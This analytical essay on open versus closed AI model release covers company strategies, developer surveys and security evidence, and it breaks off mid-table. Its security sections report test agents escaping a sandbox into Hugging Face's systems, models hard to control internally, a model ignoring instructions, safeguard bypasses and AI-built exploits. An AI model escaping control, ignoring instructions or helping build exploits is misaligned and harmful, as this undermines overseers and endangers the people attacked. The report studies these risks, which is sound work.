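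Meta changed its position on this. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the best-known supporter of open models. He wrote that releasing Llama openly would not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to invest in research, because Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models. He said open release would undercut closed providers in this way, which is close to Ball's argument.

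A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be careful about what it published. He also told investors that releasing very large models might mainly help competitors. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers by then. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, saying it hoped to open later versions.

Meta's business plan explains its decision to keep Muse closed better than its technical position does. In July, Interconnects ranked developers by their best model, and Muse Spark 1.1 put Meta sixth, behind two Chinese companies that publish their weights, so Meta had no technical lead to protect. Habibi's finding that developers with a small lead publish more often would have suggested that Meta release the weights. But in October Meta told investors that Muse was expensive to run, and that it expected to cut the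 cost more than tenfold within a year and make a profit once revenue had grown. Because Meta intends to charge for Muse, it has the same reason as OpenAI to keep its model closed.

OpenAI moved partway toward open release. Eleven days after R1's release, Sam Altman wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy, though this was not its highest priority. In August 2025 it published two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence. It said it wanted developers, companies and governments to be able to run and adapt its models on their own machines, and to build on American technology. Two days later it released GPT-5, a much stronger model, without publishing the weights.

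Releasing the gpt-oss models while keeping its best models closed makes commercial sense for OpenAI. The gpt-oss models give customers who insist on local control a reason to stay with OpenAI's tools, while customers who need the best model still have to pay. They also compete with newcomers' models, the purpose Altman had described to OpenAI's board in 2022. Competition from DeepSeek seems to have made OpenAI more open with its second-best technology but not with its best.

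Alibaba promised to go further. The weekend after K3 was announced, it said it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, after years of keeping its largest models for its own cloud. Joe Tsai, its chairman, has argued that open models encourage people to build more AI applications, which need cloud computing that Alibaba can sell. K3 had also made it less valuable to keep Qwen closed, because few customers would pay extra for a closed model if they could get a better open one elsewhere. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot, so it stood to gain from K3's success even if Qwen lost customers to K3.

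Thinking Machines, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The company has said since its launch that sharing research leads to better science. It also sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, so a popular open model of its own could bring in paying users. It had little revenue from closed models to protect. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Inkling's early training data came from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Interconnects judged Inkling strong but not in K3's class.

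Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the preceding six weeks, but did not name the lab in that passage. The lab was most likely Meta or OpenAI, since both had published weights before. Thinking Machines does not fit the description because it had no earlier models. The remark is too vague to be evidence about Meta's or OpenAI's strategy.

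Amazon's release of Ergo in December fits the same pattern as Alibaba's promise, because Amazon rents out computers and earns money whichever model runs on them. Companies that sell something used with a model have mostly been willing to give one away, while those that sell access to the model itself have kept their best weights private.

Closed developers could also respond to open competition by selling less access to their models. Semafor suggests that they might keep their strongest models secret and use them to run their own software businesses. Rivals could not distil these models without access to them, and the owners could profit without competing on the price of tokens. Investment at the frontier might then continue even if open models had made selling access unprofitable. However, diffusion would be slower, and the models' owners would have far more power.

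### How open developers pay their way

In the first 48 hours after Moonshot announced K3, requests brought its machines close to their maximum capacity, and on 19 July the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, TechNode (2026) reports. It reserved what it had for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). Businesses could still use the API.

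Moonshot had to turn away customers who wanted to pay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights help with this problem because other companies can serve the model on computers they have already bought. Moonshot's influence then grows faster than its data centres. But Moonshot earns money from this extra use only if the host pays it, which explains why K3's licence requires large resellers to sign an agreement.

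Moonshot's subscriptions and API fees were bringing in more than $100 million a year by early March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers had paid or guaranteed tens of millions of dollars in advance to secure capacity. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about 190 times Moonshot's rate. Moonshot therefore also relied on investors, raising $500 million in late 2025 and reportedly seeking more than $700 million in February.

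Other open developers have richer parent companies or different sources of money. A hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's early models, and Meituan can fund its LongCat models from its food delivery business. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot was reportedly considering the same. But the fall in Zhipu's shares after K3 suggests that funding from share sales is vulnerable to the mechanism Ball describes. Investors in an open developer can also expect lower profits when its best model loses its lead to another free one.

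Chinese AI companies receive state support, but the total is hard to calculate. Funds owned by the city of Hangzhou invested in Zhipu in 2025, and public spending on power generation has helped keep electricity cheap for Chinese data centres. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open source at a conference in Shanghai. According to Interconnects, Chinese companies originally published their models to get attention and feedback from users abroad, especially in Silicon Valley. Xi's speech may make it harder for them to stop, though he did not promise in it to pay for their training.

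Open developers can survive on these sums partly because catching up costs less than leading. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo put private investment in AI in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. To keep the market competitive, they propose that middle-sized countries jointly fund an open model, one or two steps behind the frontier, which would not have to earn a profit.

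### What would count for or against Ball

Frontier spending rose as open models improved, so open release has not stopped investment. But nobody can observe what companies would have spent without it. For example, if the four large companies would have spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 without open models, then open models reduced their spending by about 9%, even though that spending was 84% higher than a year earlier.

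A very large effect is much harder to believe. If open models had halved spending, the same companies would have spent $420 billion in three months without them, and there were not enough chips for that. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an analysis that found that TSMC's capacity to make its most advanced chips was limiting the growth of AI. Bogaart and colleagues report estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only three- to fourfold. With so many buyers waiting, any chips that one developer chose not to order would probably have gone to another customer. Up to the autumn of 2026, the shortage of chips probably held back total spending more than competition from open models did.

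That could change once chips are easier to get, and cash is already tighter. The four companies' free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. They will have to rely more on lenders and shareholders, who care about margins several years ahead. Contracts also delay any response, because a company that has promised to pay for a data centre may keep spending long after it loses confidence in the profits.

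Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its earnings from the machine to stay ahead of imitators, and by 1980 it needed rescuing. Spending can therefore stay high for years while competition destroys the profits that should justify it. They think AI developers face the same pressure, since any developer that stops to collect profits will soon fall behind.

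Ball's case would be stronger if a closed developer cut its training budget or cancelled computing contracts after an open release and cited lower prices as the reason in its internal forecasts. It would also be stronger if closed developers' margins fell only in the kinds of work the new open model did well, since a chip shortage or general slowdown would affect margins in other work too. It would gain further support if lenders charged closed developers, but not chip makers, higher interest each time an open model narrowed the gap.

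The evidence would count against Ball's argument if closed developers lost customers to open models and responded by spending more on training, with investors still willing to fund it. The most useful test would be a sudden stop in open releases, perhaps because the Chinese government forbade them. If closed developers' margins and training budgets then rose no faster than before, open competition had probably not been holding them back. Researchers would need each developer's spending on training alone and the revenue it had expected before the open models came out. Total capital expenditure would not be enough, because it also includes the cost of serving customers.

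## Surveys and case reports: who gets to use capable models

Open models could reduce closed developers' profits and still benefit the public if they bring capable AI to people who would otherwise go without it. Much of this use doesn't appear in market data, which leave out models that organisations download and run themselves. Surveys and companies' own accounts provide some evidence of it.

### Developers try open models more often than they ship them

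In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Open models were most popular in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89% in each. Mozilla found closed models ahead only in South America and Western Europe.

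Mozilla says SlashData conducted the survey on its behalf, so Mozilla presumably paid for it. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but the survey's main finding is unfavorable to open models. Among developers who used open models, 51% ran them in a live product, compared with 63% for closed models.

The difference is smaller across the whole sample because more developers used open models. About 40% of all those surveyed had an open model in production (51% of the 79% who used one), and about 45% had a closed one. Part of the shortfall for open models may also arise because anyone can download a small model out of curiosity, while a developer who has opened a paid account is more likely to have a product in mind.

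Mozilla also asked about difficulties with open models. It counted answers from 1,411 developers, more than the roughly 1,180 who were using open models at the time, so some respondents had presumably given up on these models.

| Difficulty with open models | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
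| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major difficulty | 12% |

SlashData and Mozilla conclude that poor tools for running open models hold developers back more than the models' quality or a lack of money. Their best evidence is a comparison of 954 professional developers by company size. Among users of closed models, the share with one in production rose from 54% in companies of up to 50 people to 73% in those with more than 1,000. Among users of open models, it rose only from 53% to 57%, although large companies have more money and more engineers.

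Yet cost was the difficulty developers named most often. Mozilla answers that people who had abandoned open models complained no more about cost than those who still used them, but more about day-to-day operation. The pattern in large companies may have a simpler explanation. Closed developers sell access with security certifications and data-retention promises already in place, which a large company's lawyers can approve quickly. A team that hosts its own model has to arrange these itself.

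The survey counts developers regardless of how much work their models do. A developer who uses a tiny open model to sort search results counts the same as one who runs Kimi K3. The 79% figure is therefore compatible with Menlo's estimate that open models had only 11% of the American enterprise market.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November. The committees examined the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

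| Company | Open models | Reported use | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant for guests and hosts, and summaries of support cases and calls | About 80,000 exchanges and 250,000 summaries a day |
| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families | Code review, among other tasks | At least $5,000 in computing costs for each family |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | The foundation of Composer 2, Cursor's flagship in-house model | – |

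Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap". Speed and price matter a great deal in work like this, where a model repeats the same simple task hundreds of thousands of times a day.

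Eastern Mirror reports that DoorDash's code review system sends difficult work to a closed American frontier model and simpler work to Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6. The company said this arrangement performed better and cost less than its previous one. Quartz (2026) adds that DoorDash found both Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had used before. Kimi therefore does not account for all of the improvement.

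Independent tests help explain DoorDash's choice. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) summarises results from Hugging Face's autumn report, in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of a set of software tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, compared with 70% at $13.41 each for Fable 5.

The count of 25 model families shows that DoorDash's engineers use many Chinese models, but it gives little idea of how much work those models do. If each family cost only the $5,000 minimum, DoorDash would have spent $125,000 in all, a small sum for a company of its size.

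Anysphere went furthest, because it built its own product, Composer 2, from Moonshot's base model. A base model has been pretrained but needs further training to become a useful assistant. Starting from one saved Anysphere most of the cost of building a large model from scratch. The company said Composer 2 performed about as well as leading OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost. The public learned of Moonshot's role only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

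These cases cannot show how common such use is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees describing them as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The details also come largely through the committees, and none of the companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

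### What these companies could not get from an API

Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through an API, but the developer keeps the fine-tuned model and can retire it. Airbnb can train Qwen, an open model, on its own support cases so that its case summaries include what staff need to know, and can keep using that version for as long as it likes.

Where a model is hosted also determines where customers' data goes. According to IANS, the committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. A customer of Moonshot's own API would not have that protection. Airbnb still depends on an outside company because it uses a service provider's machines, but it could move the same model to another provider.

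Anysphere needed to turn another company's model into a competing one, which closed developers rarely allow. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build rivals.

Replacing a model can be slow even when its weights are open. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Because DoorDash is under investigation, it has reason to stress how easily it could switch, so its six-month estimate is more persuasive than its claim about the other uses. The committees' chairs see that delay as the beginning of dependence on China. A closed model built into the same system might take just as long to replace, though, and its developer could force the change by withdrawing it.

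The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report calls Chinese models inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. The chairs want American companies to stop relying on these models, so their favorable description is some evidence of why companies adopt them. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. The two companies' use of the models would therefore be missing from those developers' revenue and from any estimate of diffusion based on it.

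### Downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face can count some of the derivatives that people make from open models by fine-tuning them, compressing them or converting them to a different format. In its summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, the platform counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Meta, whose Llama once dominated open AI, had about 58,000. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and by the end of November the total had passed 170,000, 凤凰网 reports. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

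Licences may help explain Qwen's position. Of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 81% had a permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models of that size, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Another 30% of the American models had no clearly stated licence.

Many derivatives add no new ability. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines. That would be nearly a fifth of all Qwen derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54 of these conversions. They still spread the technology, because they let people use a model on hardware they already own.

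Few models on Hugging Face reach many people. About 86% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Models with under a billion parameters make up 83% of downloads, and those above 100 billion make up 1%. One small model that converts sentences into numbers for search software had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Huge download totals are therefore weak evidence of access to models like K3.

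Downloads are also a poor measure of use. An automated test that fetches the same model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while Airbnb could hold 80,000 conversations a day after downloading a model once. Download counts are a better guide to which models developers prefer to build on. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

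Researchers depend heavily on open weights, as the burst of activity after LLaMA's release suggested. At the latest three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one. With an open model, a researcher can rerun an experiment years later on the same version.

Open models are much less useful than closed ones as scientific assistants. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, scored 13%, and most other open models scored below 10%. A laboratory that cannot use closed models, perhaps because its data must stay on site, currently has to rely on much weaker assistants.

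### Languages and places with no commercial supplier

Te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Māori people, has too few speakers to attract much commercial interest. According to Mozilla, a broadcaster in the country's far north has been building its own speech models for the language. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf, and a model on the phone diagnoses the plant's disease without needing a signal.

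Both examples come from Mozilla's case for open AI, and neither is evidence about frontier models. A model small enough for a phone is thousands of times smaller than K3, and diagnosing cassava disease doesn't require a model that can write software. The Māori broadcaster also cared more about controlling its recordings than about making them available to everyone. Both projects needed the freedom to build and run a model without waiting for a distant company to see a market for it.

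### Who closed release leaves out

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start because the model was good enough at finding and exploiting such flaws to be dangerous if misused.

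The partners had a head start of about five months. In September, an American frontier developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's report. The partners could use those months to check their own systems. The staff of a small hospital could benefit only indirectly, when a partner repaired software that the hospital also used. Restricted release therefore protected some outsiders, but it let one company choose who could defend themselves directly.

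Governments can also cut off access to a closed model. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Foreign businesses that relied on Fable had to find a substitute, whereas a business running downloaded weights could have kept using its model.

Even paying customers cannot always use a closed model for legitimate work. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, its staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff completed the analysis with a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, according to The AI Wire. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but any defender can face the same problem, because code that helps an investigator understand an attack could also help someone repeat it.

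In biology too, a question about how a virus escapes the immune system could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and the wording may be identical. Developers block some of these questions because one dangerous answer could do more harm than many refusals. They can check users' identities and lift restrictions for approved laboratories, but that favours institutions with staff to handle the application. It also doesn't help a cyberattack victim who had no reason to apply beforehand.

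In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairs of the two House committees argued that American companies and cyber defenders should not have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and Chinese open ones, according to the House Select Committee on China. The chairs treated price and restrictions as parts of the same problem, but the two need different remedies, because a cheaper closed model could still have refused Hugging Face's request.

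#### Models that nobody outside can use

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading closed developers, were debating a much stricter limit, which was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

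OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use prevents misuse by customers, but a model that evades control could still do damage from inside the company.

The public could still benefit from an internal model, such as through a new medicine or safer software that the developer made with it. But the developer would decide which problems to use the model on. The te reo Māori broadcaster and the Hugging Face investigators would both have to persuade the developer that their work mattered.

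### The reach of closed products

For most people, though, a closed product is the easiest way to use capable AI. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and many of them paid nothing. They needed only a phone or computer with an internet connection. Few people could afford the hardware to run K3 at home.

Companies that offer closed models have also solved many of the operating problems that the surveyed developers complained about. They maintain the machines, update the model and add capacity as demand grows.

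Many people also use open models without knowing it. An Airbnb guest who asks for a refund may be talking to Qwen, and programmers used Composer 2 before they knew it was built on Moonshot's work. Nobody has a reliable count of these indirect users, so comparing ChatGPT's audience with Hugging Face's downloads would understate the number of people who use open models.

### How much is the use worth?

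The economic benefit of a model is the difference it makes compared with the next best option, and none of these figures measures that directly. A rough calculation for Airbnb shows how much the comparison matters. If each of its 250,000 daily summaries required a model to read 5,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be 1.25 billion tokens a day. At list prices, reading them with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $6,250 a day, or about $2.3 million a year. With the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, it would cost $250 a day, or about $91,000 a year.

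If the work requires a model like Sol, Qwen might save Airbnb a couple of million dollars a year. If Luna is good enough, the saving on reading is at most $91,000, and the cost of servers and engineers could cancel it. But OpenAI had recently cut Luna's price by 80%, perhaps partly because of competition from models like Qwen. Open models can therefore save money for customers who never use them, and those savings don't appear in download counts or company case studies.

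The survey has a similar limitation. A developer who runs a model in production has decided that it works well enough to release to users, but the product may still lose money or annoy its customers. DoorDash's account is more informative because it compares cost and performance before and after a change. It would be more informative still if the company had randomly assigned its engineering teams to the old system, to Fable alone, or to Fable and Kimi together, and counted the hours its staff spent maintaining each one.

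Such an experiment would still tell us little about the speech models for te reo Māori, because there is no commercial product to compare them with. Researchers would instead have to ask speakers what they can now do in their language that they could not do before.

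## Security tests and incidents: the costs of wide release and of concentration

The Māori broadcaster and Hugging Face's investigators both benefited from models that no supplier could monitor or withdraw. A criminal who downloads such a model gets the same freedom. Researchers try to estimate the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If criminals would break into 100 companies a year without a new model and 110 with it, the marginal risk is ten break-ins a year, even if they use the model in all 110.

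Any estimate of how much a model adds depends on what people could already do without it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos was finding, without any such model. A model like Mythos therefore adds less for an expert than for someone who could never have found those flaws alone. The baseline also changes with each open release, because the model becomes part of what people already have. Ten releases can therefore add a lot together, even if each developer is right that its own model added little.

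### Controls that end with the download

Once other people have copies of a model, its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw those copies, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort, without needing to undo that training.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen report that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These systems can protect Zhipu's own service, but someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out.

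Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, so an outside check is useful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested Zhipu's previous model in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Those ten tasks stated no malicious purpose, and an honest security researcher might ask for the same work.

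### Government tests of hacking ability

CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, to measure how well models build exploits. The model receives each flaw and its fix, and scores more points for more powerful attacks. CAISI and AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the model's weights came out.

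| Model | Release | Score on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users only | 57% |

GLM-5.3 then scored 54% and Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. These figures may come from a different set-up, so they don't belong in the same table. But 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

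In its own comparison, CAISI switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability. A customer of Opus 4.8 would get less help with such work than the test suggests, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets everything it can do. The scores may therefore understate the marginal risk of the open models.

Price matters too, because an attacker can try many targets and needs only some of the attempts to succeed. In AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one long attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

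These simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results probably exaggerate what the models could do to a well-guarded company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for any open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

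### Epoch's test on Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. An attacker can use that code to work out what the fix repairs and attack people who are still using the old version. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without expert help.

The researchers gave the model a Firefox version, some simple tools and only the information public on the day of that version's release. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that they told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could steal a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

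*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each version, because it included preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of that work, so a newcomer would probably spend an amount between the computing cost alone and the full cost.

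The same method failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on the attempt. A good score on ExploitBench, which uses one part of Chrome and tells the model where the flaw is, evidently does not guarantee success against the whole browser. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

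Closed models could already do much of this. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that its public models could also build some with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3 added a way to get this ability without going through a company that could refuse. Yet Epoch used the model through paid APIs, and no provider, including Zhipu, blocked the work. These providers could have watched for this kind of misuse among their own customers, but apparently did not.

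### How little is known about biology

The public evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the models answer rather than how dangerous they are.

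GLM-5.2 also scored 91% on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, against 93% for Mythos Preview. Open models therefore have plenty of textbook knowledge. But someone who wanted to make a pathogen would also need materials and practical laboratory skill, which the test doesn't measure.

OpenAI came closer to measuring marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in 2025. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The copy still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger open models of late 2026. A more useful experiment would give some novices an open model and the rest only a search engine, then compare how many complete a harmless laboratory task.

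### The South Korean bank breaches

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that models like GLM-5.2 are a more urgent problem than a restricted model like Mythos. Saxe reasons that most criminals are not held up by one very hard task, but would gain from modest help with many tasks on machines that no AI company can monitor. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

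A series of hacks at South Korean banks came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that they exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Shinhan Bank alone reported about 25,000 affected customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits had leaked.

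Several parts of the story are less certain than the breaches themselves:

- Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI agents to test a system's defences, and the security company CrowdStrike also concluded that the attacker had used it.
- CrowdStrike named DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, as the main model behind ARTEX. This is one company's assessment, though it had examined some of the attacker's systems.
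- It is not publicly established whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or simply paid for an API. With an API, the host could have recorded the requests and closed the account.

The attacker did not rely only on open models. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike also found GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so its presence does not show how much Claude itself contributed.

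The case is poor evidence for President Lee Jae Myung's statement that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease. In one session the attacker asked for help with a security researcher's résumé, and someone with that background would already have had skills. But the personal details in the résumé were inconsistent, and police have not confirmed who was responsible. The breaches show that AI-assisted attacks can harm banks, and an open-weight model was probably involved, but they do not show that the attack depended on anyone having published the weights.

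CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports a second ARTEX campaign, in which a Chinese group used the tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) recounts that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within eleven days in October, and that CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine. The group had been active since 2021, so AI probably helped it work faster rather than giving it a new purpose.

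Spies have also misused closed models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that used Claude to do most of the work. Anthropic's safeguards had not prevented the attacks, but the company could study what the spies had done and ban their accounts.

### When a closed developer loses control

In July 2026, a closed model broke into Hugging Face without anyone having stolen or misused it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they discovered previously unknown flaws, escaped from the test environment and entered Hugging Face's working systems, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).

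Keeping weights private limits who can use a model, but it does not ensure that the developer can control the model. The incident is strong evidence that closed models are not necessarily safe, but weaker evidence that open models are safer, because open models can behave in similar ways. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions other escapes from tests, reported by Anthropic and by independent researchers. After an accident with a closed model, investigators at least know which company to ask for records. If strangers were running copies of an open model, there might be no records.

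Companies that depend on a few closed suppliers can find that all of them refuse the same legitimate work, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

They can also lose access altogether. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government limited Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, and that Anthropic suspended Fable 5.

Supporters of open weights call such suppliers single points of failure. For illustration, suppose 1,000 hospitals depend on one AI provider that fails on one day in 100. When it fails, all 1,000 lose AI together. If each hospital ran its own model and each failed just as often, the average would be the same, ten hospitals without AI per day, but only about ten would have trouble on any given day, and they could send work to their neighbours. Concentration can therefore be dangerous even when the provider is more reliable than any hospital's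 own staff would be.

Open weights do not remove this danger if everyone downloads the same model. A hidden flaw would affect all the hospitals, and nobody could make them install a corrected version. The hospitals would also have to protect the model from "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack of this kind, but gave way sooner than American closed models when CAISI designed new ones.

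### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Zhipu argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software need strong tools as much as Anthropic's chosen partners do. When it announced GLM-5.3, it offered some support for this by publishing a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Any maintainer can use the same model to check their own code.

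But a defender who finds a flaw still has to write a repair, test it, distribute it and get people to install it. An attacker needs only one working attack. Once a fix is public, the number of days that a user is exposed is:

days until the fix ships + days until the user installs it − days the attacker needs to build the attack.

If the result is negative, the user is safe. Some invented cases show how much depends on the time needed to install fixes:

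| Invented case | Until the fix ships | Until installation | To build the attack | Days exposed |
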